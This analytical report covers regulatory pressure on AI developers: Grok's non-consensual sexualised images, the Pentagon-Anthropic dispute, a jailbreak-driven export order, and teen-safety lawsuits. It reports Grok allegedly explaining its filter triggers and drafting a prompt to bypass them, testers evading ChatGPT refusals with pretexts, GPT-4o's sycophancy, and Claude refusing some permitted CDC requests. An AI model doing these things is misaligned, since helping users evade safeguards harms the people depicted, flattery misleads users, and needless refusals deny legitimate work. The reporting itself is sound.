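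None of these promises dealt with the Garante's objection, which was about personal data. Anyone can check for the warning by opening the app, but the promised investment is much harder to judge, because a company can spend money on reducing errors and still have a model that makes just as many.

### How Grok came to undress strangers

Grok has its own app and website, and also answers users publicly on X, the social network Musk controls. In late December 2025, Grok gained a feature for editing images posted on X. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and users then began asking the chatbot to undress women and children in real photographs, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*.

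The most widely quoted count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. Its researchers took the 4,621,335 posts with images that Grok's account made on X between 29 December and 8 January, and drew 20,000 of them at random. From this sample they estimated that the account had posted about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images, or 65% of everything it posted with a picture. The sample included 101 such images that appeared to depict children. Scaling up gives

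101 ÷ 20,000 × 4,621,335 ≈ 23,338.

A count of 101 has a sampling error of about 20% in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. A larger problem is that the researchers could not tell whether the people shown had consented or whether the original photographs were already sexualised, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued as Grok AI Allegedly Generated Over 20,000 Sexualised Images* explains. They also did not establish that any image was illegal. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, a stronger claim than the estimate can support.

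Another group, AI Forensics, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. The two groups used different samples and definitions, but both found that more than half of the images were of this kind. Neither could count images made in private chats. The exact number is uncertain, but Grok almost certainly produced a very large number of such images.

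### A month of blocks, investigations and restrictions

On 2 January, after Grok produced sexualised images of two minors, X acknowledged failures in its safeguards and said it was fixing them. On 5 January the European Commission, which enforces the EU's rules for large online platforms, said it was examining the images closely. According to The Decoder, X did not restrict the feature until 8 January. That month X limited image generation and editing through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. This probably reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still make them.

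Malaysia and Indonesia then announced temporary bans on Grok, and Malaysia's took effect by 12 January. The British media regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened one into xAI that week.

In mid-January xAI said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also announced a geoblock, which uses people's location to stop them from generating such images where they are illegal, as the law firm RPC describes in *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Ofcom called the measures "a welcome development" on 15 January and continued its investigation.

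The Commission considered X's fixes insufficient and opened formal proceedings against the company on 26 January, according to El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026). A spokesman said that limiting the images was not enough and that X had to eliminate them. The Commission brought the case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), although the EU's AI Act also gives it powers over general-purpose models. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is investigating whether X did so for Grok, and whether X sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's features to the platform, as the DSA requires for changes with a critical effect on risk. It can fine X up to 6% of its turnover for a breach.

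### What testers still got out of Grok

Anyone with an account and a photograph could test the new restrictions, and the results were poor. X also failed to clean up old images. On 15 January, when Ofcom welcomed the changes, 29 of the 101 images of apparent children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible in posts on X, and some others could still be reached at separate web addresses after X had removed the posts. This does not show that Grok was still making new images.

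In a February test, Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when told that the people had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on the platform.

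Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, sued the companies on 23 November. His investigators used a test account and found that Grok sometimes refused a request, then carried out nearly the same request when they reworded it. When they asked why it had refused, Grok listed the words that had triggered its filter, suggested ways around the filter and drafted a replacement prompt, which it then ran at their request. If this account is right, the filter was reacting to particular words, and the model would help users avoid it.

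Jones also alleges that users could still create such images through Grok's app and website after xAI announced its mid-January limits, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*. No court has ruled on Jones's claims. X's safety team says it strengthened the protections as soon as it learned of the abuse. It says classifiers now check each prompt before Grok generates an image and check the image afterwards, and that those who misused the tool deliberately broke its rules.

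None of the later tests gives a rate that can be compared with CCDH's figures for early January. They show that a determined user could still get Grok to make these images, but it may well have been making far fewer of them by then. That would be a partial success by the first of the five tests, because harm falls when casual users give up, but a failure by the Commission's standard of complete elimination.

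### Investigations without a verdict

No regulator had fined X or xAI over the Grok images by early December 2026, as far as the published record shows. The Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote about it. X did receive a €120m DSA fine in December 2025, but for its paid verification badges, its advertising records and its treatment of researchers. The Commission has fined only two other companies under the law, the online retailers Temu and AliExpress, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission defends its pace by saying that its decisions must stand up in court, and what happened to Italy's fine on OpenAI supports that argument somewhat. The US government has also made enforcement politically harder for the EU. The White House called the fine on X an assault on free speech, and President Trump imposed travel restrictions on Thierry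 Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law.

Vergnolle's own research examines the risk reports that X had already filed under the DSA, which requires very large platforms to report every year on the risks of their services. Grok, which later caused the scandal, was built into the platform, but none of X's three reports mentioned it as a risk. One report conceded that child sexual abuse material was a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites press reports that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025.

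By its update of 14 October, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional view, but it had obtained several more changes. Its investigators found that some pornographic posts were still visible to users who had not proved they were adults, and X fixed this. The law did not allow Ofcom to investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, but after discussions with the regulator, xAI blocked people from using that service to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothing. It later stopped users with British IP addresses from generating or viewing pornography there, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users.

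xAI went further than British law clearly required, perhaps because the open investigation into X made it want Ofcom's goodwill, or because it expected Parliament to close the gap. The description of the changes comes from Ofcom, which has a reason to present them as successes. Virginia's allegations about the standalone app suggest that the January restriction, at least, was less complete than Ofcom's description implies.

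The companies also face private claims. The British MP Jess Asato is suing xAI over sexualised images that she says users made of her with Grok. SpaceX bought xAI in February and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. The company denies liability and argues that an obviously fictitious image cannot violate anyone's right to privacy. Other plaintiffs allege that Grok created naked images from photographs of them as children, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*. Oregon sued on the same day as Virginia. Both states want court orders against practices that they say broke consumer-protection law, and Virginia also wants penalties and the return of any profits.

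The scandal also led EU governments and the European Parliament to ban AI systems that undress people without their consent, through a revision of the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* reports that the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta to check that their services did not offer banned apps. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed a new prohibition when it had not yet enforced its existing rules. Her question is fair, but a ban on a specific type of product is easier to apply than a general duty to reduce risk, because a regulator only has to show that the tool undresses people, not that the platform assessed its risks badly.

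### Where compliance was real and where it was partial

The Garante gave OpenAI a list of specific changes with deadlines. Anyone could verify most of them by visiting the website, because they were things like a notice, a form or a sign-up page. The Commission told X to eliminate the images. No filter is likely to do that completely, so X probably could not fully comply or prove that it had.

A company can meet a specific demand without fully fixing the problem behind it. In a separate case, X promised Ofcom in May 2026 that it would review reports of suspected terrorist and hate content within an average of 24 hours, and assess at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Its first quarterly figures met both targets, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X took down illegal posts, which the targets were meant to improve. X had improved the speed of its reviews, which the targets measured,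 much as Holmstrom and Milgrom would have predicted. Ofcom plans to check X's figures against its own tests, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

Outsiders could easily test Grok, which made it hard for xAI to pass off its early restrictions as a solution. Reporters and state investigators needed only an account to show that Grok still produced the images, and their findings now appear in lawsuits. No similar test exists for much of what the Garante wanted. An outsider can see that OpenAI offers a form for objecting to the use of personal data, but cannot easily find out whether the data has stopped influencing the model. Failing a test carries no penalty by itself. Reuters published its results in February, and nine months later investigators in Virginia were still describing serious gaps.

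A block costs a developer more in a larger market. Keeping its Italian users was probably worth far more to OpenAI than the cost of adding a notice and a few forms. DeepSeek was giving its chatbot away and was under no immediate pressure to earn money from Italians. Malaysia and Indonesia have more than 300 million people between them, but their blocks came only days before xAI announced its mid-January limits. Britain and California were opening investigations at the same time, and the EU was considering one, so the timing doesn't show which of them xAI was responding to.

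How far a company extends a fix beyond the country that demanded it depends largely on what the fix does to the product. OpenAI extended its new privacy information to users across Europe, since an extra web page costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from customers. xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode, so its safeguards removed something it was selling, and it applied several of them only where the law or a regulator required them. The IBM developers Lee and colleagues interviewed were similarly reluctant.

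A block gives a company a reason to comply only if complying would end the block. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a block costs a developer €200,000 a day and that meeting the regulator's conditions costs €5m. The developer recovers that money in 25 days if meeting the conditions restores the service, but gains nothing from spending it if the block will stay regardless. The Garante gave OpenAI a list of conditions for ending its block. It gave DeepSeek no comparable list when it imposed its order, though DeepSeek, which denied being subject to the law, might not have used one.

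A regulator also loses leverage when it lifts a block. The Garante let ChatGPT return in April, when OpenAI still had until the end of September to install real age verification. Once ChatGPT was back, the Garante could only threaten another block or a fine. Ofcom kept its investigation open and was still getting changes from xAI nine months later. Its approach was slower, and people could use Grok throughout.

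Three cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because they all varied together. The companies' attitudes also differed. OpenAI presented itself as cooperative in 2023 and wanted to sell to European businesses, so it might have met the Garante's terms even if they had been vaguer.

### The case against blocking

Critics of blocks argue that they punish users for a company's conduct and that users get around them. Researchers could examine both claims in Italy because the ChatGPT ban began suddenly and affected only one country. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked the activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered.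 Over the same period, Italians made significantly more use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions.

This suggests that the ban hurt users briefly and that many of them soon found a way around it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, used a larger sample and found, however, that less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code in the short term after losing ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Both papers cover only programmers, and only a short period, so they cannot show how the ban affected students, translators or small businesses.

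Evasion did not defeat the purpose of the ban on ChatGPT, which was to make OpenAI change its practices. Even if some Italians kept using the service through foreign connections, OpenAI had a reason to change, because it could not easily sell subscriptions or sign business contracts in a country where its product was officially unavailable. Evasion weakens the order against DeepSeek more, because DeepSeek's model is openly available and other companies can run it on their own servers. An order against the two Chinese companies does not cover those copies.

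National restrictions on an image tool can't fully protect a country's residents from image abuse, even if nobody evades them. A filter that applies to British internet addresses stops people in Britain from making the images, but someone in another country can still use the tool to undress a British woman in a photograph and post the result where her colleagues can see it. Her government can't restrict how people abroad use the tool unless it persuades the company to change the product everywhere.

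## The US government's disputes with Anthropic in 2026

A government that can shut a company out of a market can use that power to weaken safeguards or to strengthen them. In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop the last two limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government declared the company a risk to national security. In June the government pressed in the other direction, ordering Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic believed the government did so because of a method for bypassing the safeguards on one of them.

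### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. Military users had looser terms than the public. They could, for example, use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the two sides began discussing a new deployment on the department's own AI platform, and the department insisted on access to Claude "for all lawful uses".

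Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later described the talks in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable.

Amodei (2026) gave his reasons publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI could assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He was less absolute about fully autonomous weapons, writing that they might one day prove critical to national defence but that current models were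 too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, and it had not accepted.

A developer is well placed to judge whether its model is reliable enough to control a weapon, but it has less authority on surveillance. Amodei accepted that some of the surveillance he wanted to prevent may be legal and argued that the law had not caught up with the technology, so he was asking the department to accept a prohibition that Congress had not passed.

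The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, the dispute was mainly about who should have the final say.

### The ultimatum and its price

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Congress created that label in 2010 to exclude suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Hegseth also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the company's limits on its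 use. Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

Anthropic did not concede. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but allowed up to six months for agencies that needed time to replace it. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

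Hegseth's post went much further than the formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March. Amodei told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. He also offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the changeover.

Customers were worried all the same. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic about the measures, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic forecast that, if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total 2026 revenue. Anthropic had a reason to choose a high figure because it was trying to persuade a court to intervene, but Lin noted that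 the government had not rebutted the forecast.

The fate of the $200m agreement is less clear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. But the government later told Lin that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and she attributed this to her order suspending the measures.

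### How rivals responded

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, none of whom had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's reported agreement "safety theater". He then apologised for its tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. Amodei wrote the memo as an angry competitor, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. Still, OpenAI was ready to take the business as soon as Anthropic lost it, and a developer that expects a competitor to do this has less reason to hold out.

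In March, employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting the company. The department still went ahead with changing suppliers. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said the move away from Anthropic was roughly two-thirds complete by June, MeriTalk reported.

### Who should decide how a state uses AI

The government's case rests on democratic control of the armed forces. Voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws, but the executives of an AI company answer to neither. A military that buys from several developers might also have to follow different private prohibitions for each one. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but a commander could reasonably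 object to calling a supplier during an operation.

Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because the military then can't be sure what the technology will do.

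In Anthropic's favor, a developer knows where its model fails and may share the blame if the model kills the wrong people. Anthropic had also left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by 17 former officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines. They argue that developers cannot keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

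Both sides can accept that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but whether it may punish a developer that refuses its terms is a harder question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $100m a year from the Pentagon and $2bn from companies that also sell to the Pentagon. If officials only change suppliers, the developer's limits cost it $100m. If they also forbid those companies to deal with the developer, the limits could cost it $2.1bn. Changing suppliers is enough for the government to control how its own forces fight. Forbidding the other companies' business as well makes the developer weigh its safeguards against most of its business, including business that has nothing to do with weapons.

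### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws, and it has won in one court and lost in the other. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had misused the 2010 law. She also held that Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But she rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she cleared some agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

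The timing of the paperwork counted heavily against the department. Michael's four-page memo explaining the risk was dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. On 4 March, after the designation was final, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". Within weeks of calling the company a threat, officials were also discussing how agencies could use Mythos, Anthropic's new model with advanced cyber abilities.

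The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The court applied a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The majority held that this law does not require the supplier to have a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work that the department considered necessary and permitted by its contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

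The judges also emphasised different facts about the technology. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. The two disputed limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The appeals court looked at how Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. In 2025, the commercial version had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

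Both descriptions can be true, because the department would have to trust Anthropic again each time it installed a new version. Lin answered that the department and its contractors test every version before using it. Those tests reduce the risk, but nobody can yet guarantee that they would find a hidden fault. The same is true of every developer's models, though, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude is technically no riskier than the others.

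By late November the designation that Lin struck down was still blocked, and the one that the appeals court upheld was in force. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

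It is uncertain whether giving in would have protected Anthropic. Hegseth had set a clear condition, as the Garante did for OpenAI. But the government later argued in court that the department feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract's terms. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the measures. Michael's email suggests that a deal was still possible, so the government's argument may reflect its legal strategy more than what officials would have done.

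### The June order on foreign users

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners, against Anthropic's newest models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company had to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic sold Fable 5 for ambitious coding projects and had designed Mythos 5 for cybersecurity and biology research. Its other models stayed available.

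Anthropic turned the two models off for all customers, including Americans, to ensure it complied. It presumably had no quick way to check each user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they now need controls for checking nationality.

The government cited national security. According to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models*, Anthropic said it understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning to get around its safeguards. In its defence, the company said it had never relied on a perfect barrier. *US tells Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5 access* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to detect and stop attacks that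 got through.

That is a sensible way to design safeguards, because testers regularly find ways past them. But it doesn't show that the government overreacted. A jailbreak that yields a few forbidden answers may be tolerable, but one that unlocks a model's full cyber abilities could do serious damage before anyone notices. Nationality was an odd criterion in either case, since an American criminal could use the same method. Officials may have chosen it because export controls were the fastest tool they had.

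The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. This is weak evidence that Fable 5 had become safer, because Anthropic may have closed the loophole or may only have convinced officials that it was minor. An independent evaluator could provide stronger evidence by trying the original jailbreak again. Unlike the reporters who tested Grok, the evaluator would need to know a particular method, and publishing that method could help attackers.

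### What the pressure changed

Anthropic's two limits do well on the test of cost, because the company kept them when it faced losing a large customer and possibly billions of dollars, and was still defending them in court nine months later. The government was demanding the opposite, so Anthropic was not doing the minimum to satisfy a regulator. It may have gained some goodwill from customers and recruits, but it could not have counted on that to cover the losses it was forecasting.

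Anthropic's limits on the department's use of Claude do badly when judged by measured behaviour. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from the department or from a leak. The limits also protect fewer people as the military moves to other suppliers. If a replacement model is just as unreliable and comes without the same limits, Anthropic's refusal has not made an autonomous weapon any less likely to hit the wrong target.

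The clearest effect of the Pentagon's pressure was that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use after the department asked it to drop them all. The court record describes the negotiation, so the evidence for this link is not just timing. Anthropic also weakened its safety framework in the week of the ultimatum, but said the change was unrelated. In June the company lost sales of its best models because of government orders, so the loss is little evidence of how seriously it took the jailbreak.

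The pressure may have affected other developers more than it affected Anthropic. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. Developers that want such a contract now know what happened to Anthropic when it objected. They may decide not to propose limits at all, and outsiders would have no way of seeing which safeguards they gave up.

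## Lawsuits and laws over chatbots and teenagers

Families who believed that a chatbot had contributed to a child's death had far less power over developers than the Pentagon, which could threaten Anthropic with the loss of billions of dollars. But the families could sue, and state attorneys general and legislators soon took up their complaints. Developers have added many safeguards for teenagers since the first of these lawsuits in October 2024. Outside tests suggest that some work and others do not.

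### Character.AI and the first family lawsuits

Character.AI runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters, many designed by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. KPUG reports that she alleged a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. Two more families sued that December.

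Character.AI announced new protections for minors on the day Garcia sued, and a separate model for teenagers within days of the December lawsuit. The company must have started work on the protections before Garcia sued, so her lawsuit alone cannot explain them.

Outside testers found the protections inadequate. *Kids and teens under 18 shouldn't use AI companion apps* (Duffy, 2025) describes tests of Character.AI and two similar apps by Stanford researchers and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for parents. The testers easily got the apps to produce sexual content and dangerous advice, and concluded that nobody under 18 should use such apps. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with minors. Meta called the findings "manufactured", but then restricted such conversations for minors.

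On 29 October 2025 Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. The company gave up much more with this step than with its earlier ones, because it took the main product away from a group of existing users. The announcement came 372 days after Garcia's lawsuit. By then a federal judge had refused to dismiss her case, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information about chatbots and children, and California had passed a chatbot law. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. The lawsuit probably started this chain of events, but nobody can say which part persuaded the company.

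Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families. As a result, no court will decide in those cases whether the chatbots contributed to the deaths.

### OpenAI after the Raine lawsuit

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from seeking help. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Adam broke its terms of service by getting around its safety features, according to *Three in ten U.S. teens use AI chatbots every day*. However a court rules on that argument, safeguards for teenagers in distress need to work even when those teenagers try to get around them.

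OpenAI promised parental controls in its first response to the lawsuit and released them 34 days after the suit was filed. Parents who link their account to their child's can block use at certain hours and receive alerts when the child seems to be in danger. According to the Cyberbullying Research Center, staff review worrying conversations before OpenAI sends an alert, and the company says it may contact the emergency services if it cannot reach a parent. In October 2025 OpenAI also changed how its models answer people in distress.

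Age prediction took longer. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and began doing so in January 2026. OpenAI combined these measures with new ones, including alerts about eating disorders, in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 18 August. The company also said that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it emotionally or imply that it has feelings.

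| Pressure | Change that followed | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues Character.AI, 22 October 2024 | First new protections for minors | 0 |
| Two more families sue Character.AI, December 2024 | Separate model for teenagers announced | About 3 |
| Garcia's lawsuit and later pressure | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for minors | 372 |
| Users protest at the loss of GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI promises to restore it | About 1 |
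| The Raines sue OpenAI, 26 August 2025 | Parental controls | 34 |
| The Raines sue OpenAI, 26 August 2025 | Age prediction begins | About 147 |
| Florida sues OpenAI, 1 June 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | 78 |

These intervals show how quickly the companies acted, but not why. The evidence that pressure mattered is strongest for parental controls, which OpenAI promised in direct response to the lawsuit. It is weaker for ChatGPT for Teens, because by then Florida's claim was one of many and OpenAI was also negotiating over a new California law.

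### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Meanwhile, OpenAI's customers were pressing it in the other direction. On 7 August 2025, less than three weeks before the Raines sued, the company launched GPT-5 and removed the previous default model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. GPT-4o tended to flatter its users and agree with them, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI had withdrawn one update to the model that April because it made the problem worse. By the company's measurements, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%.

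Many users were furious. Some had built GPT-4o into their work or preferred its writing, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. Later that month, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer. GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used, remained available in ChatGPT until February 2026.

The episode shows why sycophancy is hard for a developer to remove under commercial pressure. The people who enjoy it are paying customers who notice at once when it disappears, while those it harms may not recognise the harm, and their families may learn of it only afterwards. Not all the protesters were asking for flattery, however. The one-day response also can't fairly be compared with the 34 days that parental controls took, because OpenAI only had to switch an old model back on.

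### A letter from 44 attorneys general, and a restructuring

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law in the US, first issued a warning on 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued, when 44 of them wrote to twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and several makers of companion apps. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) says that internal Meta documents had allowed its assistants to flirt with children as young as eight. In *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*, from the California Attorney General's Office, Rob Bonta promised to hold companies accountable "to the fullest extent of the law" if their choices harmed children.

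The letter set no deadline and ordered no particular change. Four days later Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and not to discuss self-harm or eating disorders with them, but it was also dealing with a scandal over the leaked documents. The attorneys general were evidently not satisfied, and in December a coalition wrote again to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others to demand stronger safeguards, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025).

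Delaware and California had more leverage over OpenAI. A nonprofit controlled the company, which wanted to restructure so that it could raise money more easily. The attorneys general of both states could review the plan because OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. According to Mondaq, they met with the company and then wrote to its board, citing reports that linked chatbot conversations to suicides and urging OpenAI to "amplify safety". OpenAI needed their consent soon, because part of a large investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on finishing the restructuring by the end of 2025.

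California and Delaware let OpenAI's restructuring proceed on 28 October 2025, after the company accepted several safety terms. Directors of the new for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also promised California that it would keep working to reduce risks to teenagers.

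These terms are more specific than anything the twelve companies conceded in response to the letter. California and Delaware could withhold something OpenAI wanted by a known date, much as Italy's privacy regulator could when it blocked ChatGPT. But the terms mostly concern who makes decisions, and outsiders can rarely see what a committee asked for in private. A committee with the power to halt a release may never use it. The states gave up most of their leverage when they said yes, as Italy's regulator did, although they can still enforce the agreement.

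### How well the safeguards work

A test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate gives a rough baseline for how ChatGPT answered teenagers before the Raine lawsuit. Researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers, and in August 2025 the group judged more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 answers to be dangerous, according to TRT Global's *ChatGPT antaa nuorille vaarallisia neuvoja huumeista, alkoholista ja itsemurhasta*. When ChatGPT refused to answer, the researchers could often get past the refusal by saying that the information was for a presentation or a friend.

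That October, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). The company also admitted that its tools failed to direct people to help 9% of the time, Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports. The 9% comes from an automated test that OpenAI designed and graded itself. The test used deliberately difficult conversations, so the result is not a failure rate for ordinary ones. The previous version failed the test 23% of the time.

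Outside testing also found an improvement, but a narrower one. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with teenage accounts for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), published that November. The chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but still missed warning signs of other conditions, such as eating disorders and psychosis. Explicit suicidal statements were central to the lawsuits and are also among the easiest signs to detect. A Meta spokesperson told Education Week (2025) that the tests came before important updates to its product.

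Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* provides the most useful evidence because the testers ran the same prompts before and after the August 2026 launch. Child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, which could be a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical service. The testers then checked what ChatGPT offered to accounts registered as 13-year-olds.

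| Share of answers that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Named a hotline, suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 77% |
| Named a hotline, depression prompts only | 63% | 3% |
| Named a hotline, substance-use prompts only | 4% | 58% |

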